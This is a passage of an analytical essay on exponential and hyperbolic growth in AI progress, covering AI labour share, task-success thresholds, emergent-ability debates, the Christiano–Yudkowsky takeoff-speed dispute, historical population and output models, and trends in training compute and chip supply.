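Suppose AI labour doubles every 3.6 months, human labour stays constant, and total labour is the sum of the two. AI labour then grows about tenfold a year. The doubling time is only an illustration, because it is METR's figure for time horizons, which do not measure the amount of labour. The table starts when AI labour is one thousandth of human labour.

| Year | AI labour (human labour = 1) | AI's share of the total | Total | Growth of the total over the past year |
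|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.1% | 1.001 | – |
| 1 | 0.010 | 1% | 1.010 | 1% |
| 2 | 0.102 | 9% | 1.102 | 9% |
| 3 | 1.02 | 51% | 2.02 | 84% |
| 4 | 10.3 | 91% | 11.3 | 459% |
| 5 | 104 | 99% | 105 | 828% |

AI goes from 10 percent of all labour to 90 percent in about two years. Let s be AI's share. The ratio of AI labour to human labour is then s/(1 − s), which doubles every 3.6 months. This ratio is 1/9 when AI's share is 10 percent and 9 when it is 90 percent. That 81-fold increase takes log₂ 81 ≈ 6.3 doublings, or about 23 months. AI's share is very small for a long time before this. Growing from a millionth of the total to 1 percent takes 13.3 doublings, or four years.

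If human labour grows too, the speed of the transition depends on the difference between the two growth rates. With continuous annual rates, the number of years AI takes to go from 10 to 90 percent of total labour is 4.4 divided by that difference. If AI labour tripled every year and human labour stayed constant, this would take four years.

The growth rate of the total, shown in the last column of the table, rises from 1 percent to 828 percent in four years, although human labour stays constant and AI labour grows at a constant rate. The total grows faster only because AI labour makes up more and more of it. While AI's share is small, the total's growth rate is proportional to that share and so rises exponentially, as it also does in a double exponential. Someone who saw only the total in the first three years could easily mistake it for super-exponential growth. But the rate cannot exceed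 AI's own growth rate of 908 percent a year, and after year 5 the total is an almost perfect exponential.

In any measure that adds the work of people and machines together, such as the output of a company or a country, a rising growth rate is not enough to show that AI itself is improving at a rising rate.

### Passing a threshold

A growing quantity sometimes has no visible effect until it passes some level, and then has most of its effect at once. Suppose a job costs $100 when a person does it and $1,000 when an AI does it equally well, and the AI's cost halves every six months. After 20 months the AI is cheaper. A buyer who cares only about price gives the AI none of the work in month 19 and all of it in month 21, though the AI's cost fell at the same rate throughout.

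With many buyers, the switch is only as abrupt as they are alike. If the job costs $100 everywhere, they all switch together. If the human cost ranges from $50 to $200, the AI's cost has to halve twice to get from the top of the range to the bottom, and the switch takes a year. If the range is a thousandfold, it takes five years. Faster progress shortens all of these times in proportion. (Real buyers also take time to change how they work, which spreads the switch out further.)

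Thresholds of quality work in the same way. Human chess players differ enormously in strength, so programs took four decades to pass them all, and only the win over the best player made world news. Go is a board game that was much harder for programs, but once they reached professional level, they passed the top players far more quickly. In September 2015, no program had beaten a professional in an even game. Six months later, Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, 4–1.

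The most dramatic thresholds are those where growth begins. In a nuclear reactor, each generation of neutrons produces the next. If every 1,000 neutrons produce 999, the population falls to about 1/22,000 of its starting size over 10,000 generations, whereas if they produce 1,001, it grows about 22,000-fold. An engineer can move a reactor from the first case to the second with a very small, smooth change.

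### From "sometimes" to "usually"

A long task usually consists of many steps, and one bad mistake can ruin all of it. If an AI succeeds at each of 100 steps 99 percent of the time, and the steps are independent, it finishes the whole task 37 percent of the time (0.99^100). At 99.9 percent per step, it finishes 90 percent of the time. Success on the whole task rises from 10 percent to 90 percent when success per step rises from only 97.7 percent to 99.9 percent, a difference that would barely show on a test of single steps.

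The failure rate per step is the better thing to watch. It falls from 2.3 percent to 0.1 percent in about four and a half halvings. If it halves every 7 months, attempts at the task go from mostly failing to mostly succeeding in about two and a half years.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the same idea to METR's tasks. He assumed that an AI agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of work, measured by how long the work takes a person. Its success rate then falls with the length of the task as the number of atoms in a radioactive sample falls with time:

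S(t) = 2^(−t/T₅₀),

where t is the length of the task and T₅₀, the half-life, is the 50 percent time horizon. The model explains why an agent that can do a day's work can't simply do it twice. If it has a 50 percent chance of getting through Monday's work, it has only a 25 percent chance of getting through Monday's and Tuesday's.

The formula also gives the horizon for any other success rate. The 80 percent horizon should be 0.32 times the 50 percent horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet the measured ratio is about 0.25, which Ord considers close enough given the noise. To complete tasks of the same length at a higher success rate, the agent must improve by the following amounts.

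| From 50% success to | Doublings of the horizon | At 7 months each | At 3.6 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.6 | 11 months | 6 months |
| 90% | 2.7 | 19 months | 10 months |
| 99% | 6.1 | 43 months | 22 months |
| 99.9% | 9.4 | 66 months | 34 months |

The step from 50 to 80 percent is slightly longer, at two doublings or 14 months, when calculated from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's measured horizons.

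In February 2026, Ord concluded that the assumption of a constant failure rate was probably wrong. Gus Hamilton had fitted METR's data with a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution, which has an extra parameter, k, that lets the failure rate change during a task. The rate is constant if k is 1 and falls as the task goes on if k is below 1. Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* reports that k was significantly below 1 for every model, clustered around 0.6, and hardly changed as models got better. For people, k was about 0.37, so a person with the same 50 percent horizon as an AI does better on very long tasks and worse on very short ones.

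The correction makes a considerable difference. The table compares a constant failure rate with k = 0.6 for an eight-hour task as the 50 percent horizon repeatedly doubles.

| 50% horizon | Success, constant failure rate | Success, falling failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.4% | 9% |
| 2 hours | 6% | 20% |
| 4 hours | 25% | 35% |
| 8 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 16 hours | 71% | 63% |
| 32 hours | 84% | 74% |
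| 64 hours | 92% | 82% |

With a constant failure rate, the AI goes from almost never succeeding to succeeding half the time in three doublings. With a falling failure rate, the change begins earlier and takes much longer. Going from 50 percent success to 99 percent then takes about 10 doublings instead of 6, and even at 3.6 months per doubling, those 10 doublings take three years.

Nobody knows which curve is right at reliabilities as high as 99 percent. METR's own curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull, but under the Weibull the 99 percent horizon is only a twentieth as long. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull but calls these horizons deeply uncertain. The uncertainty matters because a company that can't check every piece of work needs to know when an AI will be right 99 times in 100, and neither curve predicts that date reliably.

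### Are the jumps in the model or in the score?

Researchers have argued over a similar effect in language models since 2022. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not, so nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, give the example of adding three-digit numbers. A model with 6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in its network, got 1 percent of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8 percent, and one with 175 billion got 80 percent.

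*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that such jumps came from the way researchers scored the answers. A sum usually counts as right only if every digit is right. If a model gets each digit right independently with probability q, it gets a five-digit answer right with probability q⁵. As q rises from 60 to 80 to 95 percent, the score goes from 8 to 33 to 77 percent. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by counting how many digits had to change to make the answer correct, the improvement looked smooth.

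They also noted that a model that solves one problem in a thousand will most likely score zero on a test of 100 problems, and so seem to lack the ability. With more questions, GPT-3's accuracy rose above chance earlier and more gradually. They also made ordinary image-recognition networks appear to have emergent abilities just by choosing a suitable scoring method.

Berti and colleagues find this less conclusive than it seems. If a model answers 2724 to 4237 + 5487, where the correct answer is 9724, it has only one digit wrong but is off by 7,000, so counting correct digits may not measure skill at arithmetic. The smooth curves from the larger tests were also plotted on a logarithmic axis, where a rise from below 10 percent to nearly 100 percent looks modest.

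Later experiments found jumps that remain even with a more gradual score. Du and colleagues tested models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on multiple-choice exams and scored them by the probability they gave to the correct answer. Performance stayed near chance until the models' general error in predicting text fell below a certain level, and then rose quickly. Gu and colleagues trained models on ordinary web text mixed with invented biographies. Below a critical proportion of biographies, the models memorised almost none of them, even after seeing each fact thousands of times.

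Some tasks have a minimum requirement that a model must meet before it can solve them. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval problem that a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, cannot solve unless it has enough layers. Changing how such a task is scored cannot make the improvement gradual.

A third explanation is random variation between training runs. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), Zhao and colleagues trained 200 to 250 small transformers of each size on counting and addition. Models of the same size differed only in their random starting conditions. At many sizes, the models fell into two groups, one that had learned the task and one that had not. The chance that a model learned the task rose smoothly with size. A laboratory that trains one model of each size would see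 either a jump or a smooth climb, depending on which group each model fell into.

The jumps mostly disappear when researchers pool many different models. Sun and Wang analysed 1,186 language models on six benchmarks and 4,569 on six harder ones, and found no sharp transition on any of the twelve. This is compatible with the other results, because pooling models that jump at different sizes gives a smooth curve.

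Both sides have found something real, and how common each kind of jump is remains unsettled. Krakauer and colleagues think that score curves, whether smooth or abrupt, can't settle the question, and that researchers should look for a new mechanism inside the network. The argument about scoring matters less to users, though. Someone who needs the right sum can't use an answer with four of its five digits correct, so the all-or-nothing score is appropriate for them, and the jump in usefulness is real even if the underlying skill improved smoothly.

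These jumps are also measured against model size, so they may not be sudden in time. Accuracy on three-digit addition rises from 8 to 80 percent over a thirteenfold increase in parameters, with no model in between. If the largest models had doubled in size every six months, that increase would have taken nearly two years.

### What people expect

People are bad at extrapolating exponential growth. For *Misperception of Exponential Growth* (1975), the psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people a series such as 3, 7, 20, 55, 148, described as a yearly index of pollution, and asked what the index would be five years later. Each number is about 2.7 times the last, so the answer is around 22,000. In such tasks, it was not unusual for two thirds of the participants to give less than a tenth of the correct value. Neither an explanation of exponential growth beforehand nor everyday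 experience with growing quantities helped.

An estimate that is ten times too low is 3.3 doublings behind. If the doubling time is 3.6 months, someone who makes this mistake will see an event a year before they expect it, even if the growth rate stays the same.

Experts who understand the mathematics of exponential growth can still be surprised, because they have to guess where the thresholds are. In an exchange that began in November 2021, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two writers on AI risk, estimated the chance that an AI could win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by 2025. Christiano recorded in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* that he put the chance below 8 percent and Yudkowsky above 16 percent. In July 2025, experimental models from Google and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold.

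Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that this result was not the jump it appears to be. The five problems were no harder than ones AI systems could already solve, and the sixth was much harder than any they had solved. Christiano had warned beforehand that a gold medal was a noisy measure because in some years the problems happen to suit machines. The result surprised many people mainly because steady progress had reached the gold-medal threshold sooner than they expected.

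### The dispute over slow and fast takeoff

Christiano and Yudkowsky's bet was part of a larger disagreement about whether AI will transform the world gradually or all at once. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) argued that the change will be gradual. He calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Likewise, an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year one. Even a slow takeoff would be fast compared with growth of 3 percent a year, at which output takes 23 years to double. Doubling in four years requires growth of 19 percent a year.

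Christiano's main argument is that a slightly worse version of something is easier to make than the thing itself, so someone will build a slightly worse AI before anyone builds an extremely powerful one. The slightly worse AI will already be enormously valuable, and companies will compete to build and use it. The economy will therefore be changing rapidly before the most powerful systems exist. On this view, a slow takeoff brings large effects sooner than a fast one, because weaker systems also have large effects.

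Yudkowsky accepted in 2021 that weaker AI systems would come first, but denied that their effects would be proportionate. A chimpanzee's brain has nearly everything that a human brain has, yet chimpanzees have not gone a tenth of the way to the Moon. An hour before the first working nuclear reactor, there was one just short of a chain reaction, and it produced no useful power. He argued that one can always find some quantity that changed smoothly, but that the consequences need not change smoothly with it. He also expected regulation and slow-moving institutions to limit the early systems' effect on the economy, so world output could stay on its usual trend until an AI arrived that could override those obstacles.

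Christiano responds to the chimpanzee example by arguing that evolution did not select chimpanzees for their ability to use technology. When a process improves one thing, other things can change abruptly as side effects. AI developers, by contrast, are trying to make their systems useful, so usefulness should rise more steadily. Yudkowsky replies that if a small change to a brain can bring general intelligence, developers may come upon a similar change in AI.

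Yudkowsky counted AlphaGo among several cases in which progress was more abrupt than believers in smooth progress had expected. Christiano instead attributed the leap to a large laboratory taking up a problem that small teams had worked on. He doesn't expect a similar leap in an industry that has already spent enormous sums and tried the easy improvements.

Much of this depends on whether general intelligence has a central ingredient that a system either has or lacks. If it does, measurements of earlier systems might not show what was coming; otherwise, they should give a fair indication. The record of past technology somewhat favours Christiano's view. AI Impacts considers large jumps extremely rare across all technologies and is not convinced by any argument that AI will be an exception, though it regards the question as open. But Yudkowsky's case depends on AI being unlike most technologies,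 so the rarity of jumps in other technologies can't refute it.

Christiano's definition also has a weakness, because AI's growth barely changes total output while its share is small. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* points out that AI could improve steadily and still have no major effect on world output until just before it transformed the economy. In the discussion below the post, Christiano took the simplest case, in which AI output adds to human output, and found that the boundary between slow and fast takeoff is where AI output triples every year. Total output first doubles in one year when AI output grows from 100 to 300 percent of human output. In the four years before that, AI output grows from almost nothing to 100 percent of human output, which nearly doubles the total, and any growth in human output makes up the difference.

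The same calculation works for other growth rates, with human output constant.

| Yearly growth of AI output | AI output when the first one-year doubling begins (human output = 1) | Growth of the total in the four years before |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 2.0 | 185% |
| 3-fold | 1.0 | 98% |
| 5-fold | 0.33 | 33% |
| 10-fold (doubling every 3.6 months) | 0.12 | 12% |

The total has to double in those four years for the takeoff to count as slow. When AI output grows tenfold a year, the takeoff is fast by Christiano's definition, even though AI output follows an exact exponential with no jumps.

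Christiano said in that discussion that he had raised his probability of a fast takeoff from 30 percent to between 40 and 50 percent. Nearly all of the increase came from cases close to the boundary, and he put less than 10 percent on a transformation that seems to come from nowhere. He thought AI's output was already more than tripling each year, but that several things would slow a takeoff, chiefly that people and AI are likely to produce more together than the sum of what each could produce alone. An AI that handles short tasks well makes the person who handles the long ones more productive, so it raises output long before it can replace anyone. A critic in the discussion agreed with him about the shape of AI progress but thought this effect too small to matter.

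A continuous transition can still be fast. In a 2023 report, Davidson defined takeoff as the time between AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and AI that could automate all of them. His model has no jumps, though it includes AI's contribution to AI research. He gave a 50 percent chance that takeoff would last less than three years, and about a 10 percent chance that it would last less than three months.

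*Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* calls paths of this kind "continuous, but fast" and compares them to the Industrial Revolution. On a chart of the last 10,000 years, world output fits a single hyperbolic curve, yet industrial growth appears suddenly at the end. To people living at the time, the change was gradual, taking several generations.

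## The record of world population and output

Estimates of world population over nearly two thousand years fit a hyperbola closely, and the date of that hyperbola's singularity has now passed. In November 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois published a formula in the journal *Science*:

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99.

Here N is the number of people alive and t is the year. The bracket reaches zero, and N becomes infinite, on Friday, 13 November 2026. Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, takes the choice of a Friday the 13th as a sign that the date was partly a joke. On that day, the world had a little over 8 billion people.

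### From 1960 to Friday the 13th

Biologists usually assumed that crowding slows a population's growth, because animals compete for food. Von Foerster and his colleagues argued that people can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population may cope with its environment better than a small one. They let the growth rate rise with population and estimated how strongly it did so from 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958, after discarding figures that seemed to be copied from others. The best fit had a growth exponent p of 2.01, so the growth rate was almost exactly proportional to population. The typical error was 7 percent, and the margin on the date was plus or minus five and a half years.

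They also calculated how accurately earlier rulers could have predicted the date from the figures of their own day. Charlemagne would have been within 300 years, Elizabeth I within 110 and Napoleon within 30. The formula does worse when run backwards, placing the first human being 200 billion years ago, long before the universe began.

The table compares the formula with the population estimates in Kremer (1993), *Population Growth and Technological Change*, as the economist Brad DeLong restates them for Equitable Growth. The last two rows use the growth rate in a single year.

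| Period | Population | Doubling time, estimates | Doubling time, 1960 formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–1000 | 170 to 265 million | 1,560 years | 1,030 years |
| 1000–1500 | 265 to 425 million | 730 years | 520 years |
| 1500–1750 | 425 to 720 million | 330 years | 270 years |
| 1750–1850 | 720 million to 1.2 billion | 140 years | 160 years |
| 1850–1950 | 1.2 to 2.5 billion | 94 years | 84 years |
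| 1950–2000 | 2.5 to 6 billion | 40 years | 33 years |
| 1968 | growing 2.1% a year | 33 years | 41 years |
| 2020 | growing about 1% a year | 70 years | 5 years |

Roodman dates the peak in the population growth rate to 1968, though in other series it comes a few years earlier. Even in the United Nations' high projection, growth slows to 0.7 percent a year by 2100, a rate at which the population would double in about a century.

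For decades after 1960, the formula's predictions looked too low. In 1987 Umpleby published an article in *Science* called "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Willms notes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that population was still ahead in 1994, about halfway between the 1960 article and its doomsday date. *End of the world in 2026?* plots the formula against later data and shows the two diverging around 2000. For the start of 2020, the formula gave 27 billion people, but the actual population was under 8 billion.

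### More people, more ideas, more food

Von Foerster and his colleagues said little about how cooperation speeds up growth. Kremer supplied a mechanism, which has three steps.

The first is that more people have more ideas. An idea differs from a field or a tool in that everyone can use it at once. If each person is equally likely to think of an improvement, and everyone can copy it, the growth rate of technology is proportional to population:

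growth rate of A = gP,

where A is the level of technology, P is population and g is a constant.

Second, better technology produces more food. Output is A · P^α, where α is below 1 because land is fixed, so each extra worker adds less than the one before.

The third step, from Thomas Malthus, is that more food lets more children survive, so population rises until income per person is back at subsistence. Income per person is A · P^(α−1). If that stays constant, P must be proportional to A^(1/(1−α)). If α is two thirds, a 1 percent improvement in technology eventually raises population by about 3 percent.

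Population therefore grows 1/(1−α) times as fast as technology, and technology grows in proportion to population. Putting these together gives

dP/dt = (g/(1−α)) · P²,

which is hyperbolic growth with p = 2. The result doesn't depend on getting the first step exactly right. Suppose that a given number of people add a fixed amount to technology each year, instead of a fixed percentage. With α at two thirds, p is then 5/3, and there is still a singularity.

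Kremer's estimates of p from the population record were between 2.0 and 2.2. He also compared societies that had no contact with one another's technology. Those that started with more people had faster technological change and population growth, as the mechanism implies.

The third step failed. In Open Philanthropy's report on explosive growth, Davidson dates the change to about 1880, when people in the richest countries began to have fewer children as they became richer. One explanation is that better technology made education more valuable, so parents had fewer children and invested more in each. World population kept accelerating until the 1960s because death rates in poorer countries were falling faster than birth rates. Then births fell there too. Women had 4.97 children on average in the early 1950s and 2.47 in the late 2010s. The 1960 article had named lower birth rates as the way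 to avoid the outcome it predicted, and said this would require families of just over two children.

People went on having ideas and producing more food, but the extra food no longer led to extra people. Output per person in the leading economies has grown by about 2 percent a year since 1900, with no upward trend. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, count it in favour of this family of theories that it explains both the long acceleration and the levelling off. (Whether AI workers could stand in for the missing people is a separate question.)

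### Roodman's model of world output

Output may be a better test of the theory than population, because a society can become more inventive by getting richer as well as larger. In *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, Roodman (2020) fitted a model to gross world product from 10,000 BC to 2019. The series starts at $1.6 billion, the output of 4 million people living on $400 a year each, and ends at $73.6 trillion.

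Roughly, the model is

growth rate of Y = s · Y^B + δ + a random shock,

where Y is output, s sets the pace and δ allows for things wearing out or being forgotten. B equals p − 1, so growth is hyperbolic if B is above zero. The shocks are the new part. Earlier researchers drew a smooth curve and treated history's departures from it as errors. In Roodman's model, a plague or an early invention changes the level of output, and through it all later growth. The mathematics comes from the theory of share prices and options. When Roodman simulated 20 histories from 10,000 BC, output in one of them became infinite by 3000 BC, while in others it was still finite in AD 5000.

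In the best fit, B is 0.55, so p is 1.55. Starting from the output of 2019, the median date of divergence is 2047, with a 95 percent range of plus or minus 16 years, and the chance that output never diverges is about 1 in 10^69. That probability assumes the model is exactly right. Roodman doesn't believe this, and the model's record is evidence against it.

To check the model, Roodman fitted it only to the data before each date and compared its forecasts with what happened next. If the model were right, the outcomes would be spread evenly across the range of forecasts, in no particular order. Instead, output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above at least 90 percent of the simulations, and all four figures since 1990 were low in the forecast range. A hyperbola with p = 1.55 that diverges in 2047 would have been growing by about 6.5 percent a year in 2019, but world output had doubled over the previous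 19 years, an average of 3.7 percent a year.

Slow growth also makes the projected date of the singularity later. With data only up to 2000, the median date was 2031. Adding 19 more years of data moved it back 16 years, to 2047. The same model fitted to population alone projects a singularity in 2175.

Roodman still thinks the acceleration needs less explaining than the steady growth since. If an economy doubles its workers, machines and skills in a generation, and its technology doubles too, output rises fourfold. If people reinvest the same share of output, every input triples in the next generation and output rises ninefold. Standard growth models avoid this acceleration by assuming that technology improves at a fixed rate, whatever the economy invests in it. Roodman therefore takes the infinity as a sign of instability, which could also mean collapse. In one of his simulations, growth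 uses up natural resources, and output shoots up before falling to almost nothing.

### One hyperbola or several exponentials

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) instead treats world output as the sum of several exponentials, each with its own constant growth rate. Output from a new way of life starts very small, grows much faster than output from the old one and eventually dominates the total, just as AI labour does when it grows beside a constant amount of human labour. In a version from 2000, the best fit to two million years of data has four exponentials.

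| Part | Doubling time | Largest part from |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 2 million BC |
| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BC |
| Unnamed | 58 years | 1730 |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 |

The sum of exponentials has an average error of 1.8 percent, against 10 percent for the best hyperbola, which diverges in 2004. Hanson suspects that the unnamed exponential appears only because the industrial revolution was more gradual than a plain sum allows. He prefers a version with three exponentials and an adjustable sharpness for each transition. In that version, the industrial exponential doubles every 6.3 years but becomes the larger part of the total only in 2020.

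Hanson's account has no singularity, but if the mode that follows industry speeds up growth by as large a factor as earlier modes did, output will double every week or two. Hanson thinks this change could come within a century. Roodman points out that a long enough series of such jumps, with shorter and shorter gaps between them, would still lead to a singularity.

The closer fit of Hanson's exponential models is weaker evidence against a plain hyperbola than it seems. Each version has eight adjustable parameters and the hyperbola has three, so his models should fit better even if the hyperbola is right. The slow growth of recent decades doesn't favour his models either, because the economy has been taking 19 years to double, and under his models the doubling time should be falling towards 6.3 years.

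Roodman's run of three high outcomes followed by four low ones is stronger evidence against a single hyperbola. Random shocks around one curve should not cluster like that, whereas a separate industrial revolution would produce that pattern. Roodman accepts that growth may have accelerated in episodes, but he objects that Hanson's model has no theory of what starts a new mode. Taken literally, the model implies that industry was already growing, invisibly, among our ancestors two million years ago.

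### How good are the ancient figures?

The two readings differ most about the farming era. Between 10,000 BC and 1500, population rose about a hundredfold. With p = 2, the growth rate should also have risen a hundredfold, and with p = 1.55, about thirteenfold. If farming was a single exponential mode, the rate should have stayed roughly constant once farming became dominant. Both sides agree that growth sped up after 1500, so the earlier figures matter most for deciding between them.

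The early population figures are very poor. Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, traced Kremer's numbers for 10,000 BC to 400 BC to one speculative paragraph in an older book. Most of the early estimates come from an atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, who wrote that they "haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." Published estimates rarely differ by more than 30 percent, but this agreement is weak evidence of accuracy because their compilers copied from one another.

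Whether population growth accelerated before 1500 depends on the population in the year 1. If it was 170 million, growth was much faster in the next 1,500 years than in the 10,000 before. If it was about 230 million, a single exponential fits the whole period from 10,000 BC to 1500. One database that Roodman uses gives the figure for that year an uncertainty of 75 percent. Even if the estimates are right, they show growth slowing for a time, with population doubling about every 570 years in the last millennium BC and every 1,560 years in the next millennium.

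Garfinkel fitted a growth law to the population figures up to 1700 and got a value of p between 0.8 and 1.5, a range that includes exponential growth. He gives this result little weight because the data are too poor to support any conclusion. He also tried radiocarbon data, which use the number of dated remains from each period to roughly estimate population. These data show bursts of growth at different times in different regions, which Garfinkel linked to the spread of intensive farming. But changes in how people live also affect what remains they leave, and Garfinkel thinks there is about a one-in-three chance that the data are useless for this purpose.

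Roodman replied that Garfinkel was mostly testing whether p equals 2, but that any p above 1 leads to a singularity. Roodman had tested his own result by shifting the old figures up or down, by a factor of 2.7 for the oldest and by less for later ones. The median date stayed between 2043 and 2050. This suggests that errors in the same direction would have little effect on the result, but the test does not cover an error in one crucial figure, such as the one for the year 1.

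In the discussion of Garfinkel's post, Christiano agreed that the figures for the years 1 to 1500 are too noisy to use, but he thought losing them made little difference to the question. The better data since 1500 show continuous acceleration, and in his view three exponentials fit them badly. Garfinkel answered that one long transition could also produce the curve after 1500, and that potatoes and maize from the Americas gave the Old World a boost unrelated to any trend. He ended up finding the two readings about equally plausible.

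That seems right for the ancient record, and better statistics alone won't change it. The choice also affects forecasts less than one might expect. In Garfinkel's reading, the growth rate has already jumped twice, and someone who knew only that would think a third jump more likely than not.

### What broke the curve

The dispute over ancient data does not affect the account of how hyperbolic population growth ended, because the modern figures are good. The hyperbola failed after fitting for some nineteen centuries, and its fit gave no warning. The growth rate turned down about thirty years before population fell below the curve, but that was too late to help anyone who had relied on the curve in 1960. Data on families, unlike population totals, offered an earlier sign, because births in the richest countries had begun to fall as incomes rose some eighty years before the formula appeared.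 Growth was hyperbolic only while every link in the feedback loop held, and it ceased to be so when more food no longer led to more people.

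## Trends in compute and algorithmic progress

AI researchers have better data on the causes of growth than historians of population, who have to infer those causes from the same few figures that record the growth. AI researchers can measure the two inputs to capability, compute and algorithmic progress, separately from capability itself. If both inputs grow at constant rates, a lasting acceleration in capability must have some other cause.

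### Multiplying two exponentials

If compute grows as e^(at) and algorithmic efficiency as e^(bt), then effective compute, their product, grows as

e^(at) · e^(bt) = e^((a+b)t).

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. When both grow exponentially, so does effective compute, and its growth rate is the sum of theirs. Training compute for the strongest language models has been growing about fivefold a year, or 2.3 doublings. If efficiency grows threefold a year, or 1.6 doublings, effective compute grows 15-fold, or 3.9 doublings, which means it doubles every 3.1 months. If training compute grew fourfold a year instead, effective compute would grow 12-fold and double every 3.3 months.

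The sum of AI labour and human labour can grow at a rising rate for years even if the growth rate of neither part rises. The growth rate of a product, however, rises only if at least one factor's growth rate rises.

Genewein and colleagues multiply yearly growth factors of 1.5 for computing power per dollar, 2.5 for investment and 3 for algorithms. They round the result, 11.25, down to tenfold a year as a cautious estimate. After ten years, tenfold and 15-fold yearly growth differ by a factor of 58.

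### The largest training runs

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that the training compute of language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90 percent confidence interval of four- to sixfold. Over that time, the training compute of the top five models grew about 10,000-fold. The research site Our World in Data reports growth of 4.3-fold a year since 2010 for notable AI models of all kinds. The two annual rates cover different sets of models, so the higher rate for language models doesn't show that growth has sped up.

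Growth in the compute used for the largest training runs may have slowed recently. Epoch AI estimated that xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ calculations to train. The highest estimate in the December 2026 data from Our World in Data is 9.4 × 10²⁶, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released 14 months after Grok 4. The record therefore rose 1.9-fold over those 14 months, whereas the trend of fivefold growth per year would have produced a 6.5-fold rise.

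This is weak evidence because about half of the notable models have no compute figure, and many of those are the newest leading ones, so a larger run may be missing. Developers also don't always use extra compute for one bigger run. According to a newsletter listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI focused on further training of a smaller model.

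The cost of training has risen 3.5-fold a year and chip performance per dollar about 1.5-fold. These multiply to give the roughly fivefold annual growth in training compute, with spending accounting for about three quarters of it on a logarithmic scale.

Physically, training compute grows because developers use more chips, use better ones and run them for longer. Epoch AI attributes 40 to 48 percent of the growth to the number of chips, depending on whether the sample is the top ten models or the top five. It also finds that training runs have grown 1.4-fold longer each year since 2020, and expects them to reach a practical limit of about nine months around 2027. There is a limit because chips and methods keep improving, so a developer who waits and then does a shorter run with better ones can finish sooner or end up with a better model.

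If runs stopped getting longer and nothing else changed, growth would fall from fivefold to 3.6-fold. Developers could make up the difference by using still more chips, if they could get them.

### The supply of chips

The table gives Epoch AI's estimates of several trends in computing hardware, with doubling times.

| Quantity | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute, frontier language models, since 2020 | 5-fold | 5.2 months |
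| Training cost | 3.5-fold | 6.6 months |
| Largest single data center, since August 2024 | 3.3-fold | 7 months |
| Computing power of chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5-fold | 9 months |
| Chip performance per dollar, since 2023 | 1.49-fold | 1.7 years |

Training compute has been growing about twice as fast as the computing power of newly sold chips. This can continue only while the largest training runs use a growing share of the world's chips.

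Training compute still has room to grow. AI companies often count chips in H100 equivalents, after the Nvidia chip that led the market in 2023. A million H100s running at 40 percent of their rated speed could do the estimated computation used to train GPT-6 Astra in about four weeks. By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold the equivalent of roughly 20 million H100s.

Epoch AI found in October 2026 that growth in the computing power of chips sold each quarter had slowed from roughly sixfold in 2023 to 2.5-fold a year since 2024. But 2023 was exceptional, because ChatGPT and GPT-4 had set off a rush to buy the new H100. Signs of a further slowdown since 2024 are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Rubin, Nvidia's next generation of chips.

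New chip generations make short-term trends unreliable. Performance per dollar was nearly flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the total computing power in shipments of the chips Broadcom supplies for Google doubled in one quarter of 2026. Doubling every quarter would mean 16-fold growth a year, which is unlikely to last.

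The growth rate of the total stock of chips changes more slowly than that of sales. If sales had always grown 2.5-fold a year, the stock would grow at that rate too. After a surge like that of 2023, the stock keeps growing faster than sales for a while, because new sales are large compared with all earlier sales. Epoch AI estimated that the stock has grown an average of 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Its growth was about threefold in 2025 and 2.6-fold in the latest yearly estimate, so most of the slowdown in sales growth is now reflected in the stock's growth.

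Capacity to run AI agents has grown faster than either. Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that it rose 4.6-fold in a year, while the raw speed of the same chips at 8-bit arithmetic, a low-precision kind common in AI, rose 2.6-fold. The two rates can differ because running a model also depends on how much memory a chip has and how fast it can read from it, and newer chips can improve more on these than on arithmetic. The estimate covers one year and one kind of work, and Epoch AI expects the pace to slow.

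Demand for tokens, the small pieces of text that language models read and write, appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply them (Sevilla 2026, *Is a compute crunch coming?*). A developer short of chips has to choose between serving customers and training its next model.

### Why spending can't outgrow the economy for long

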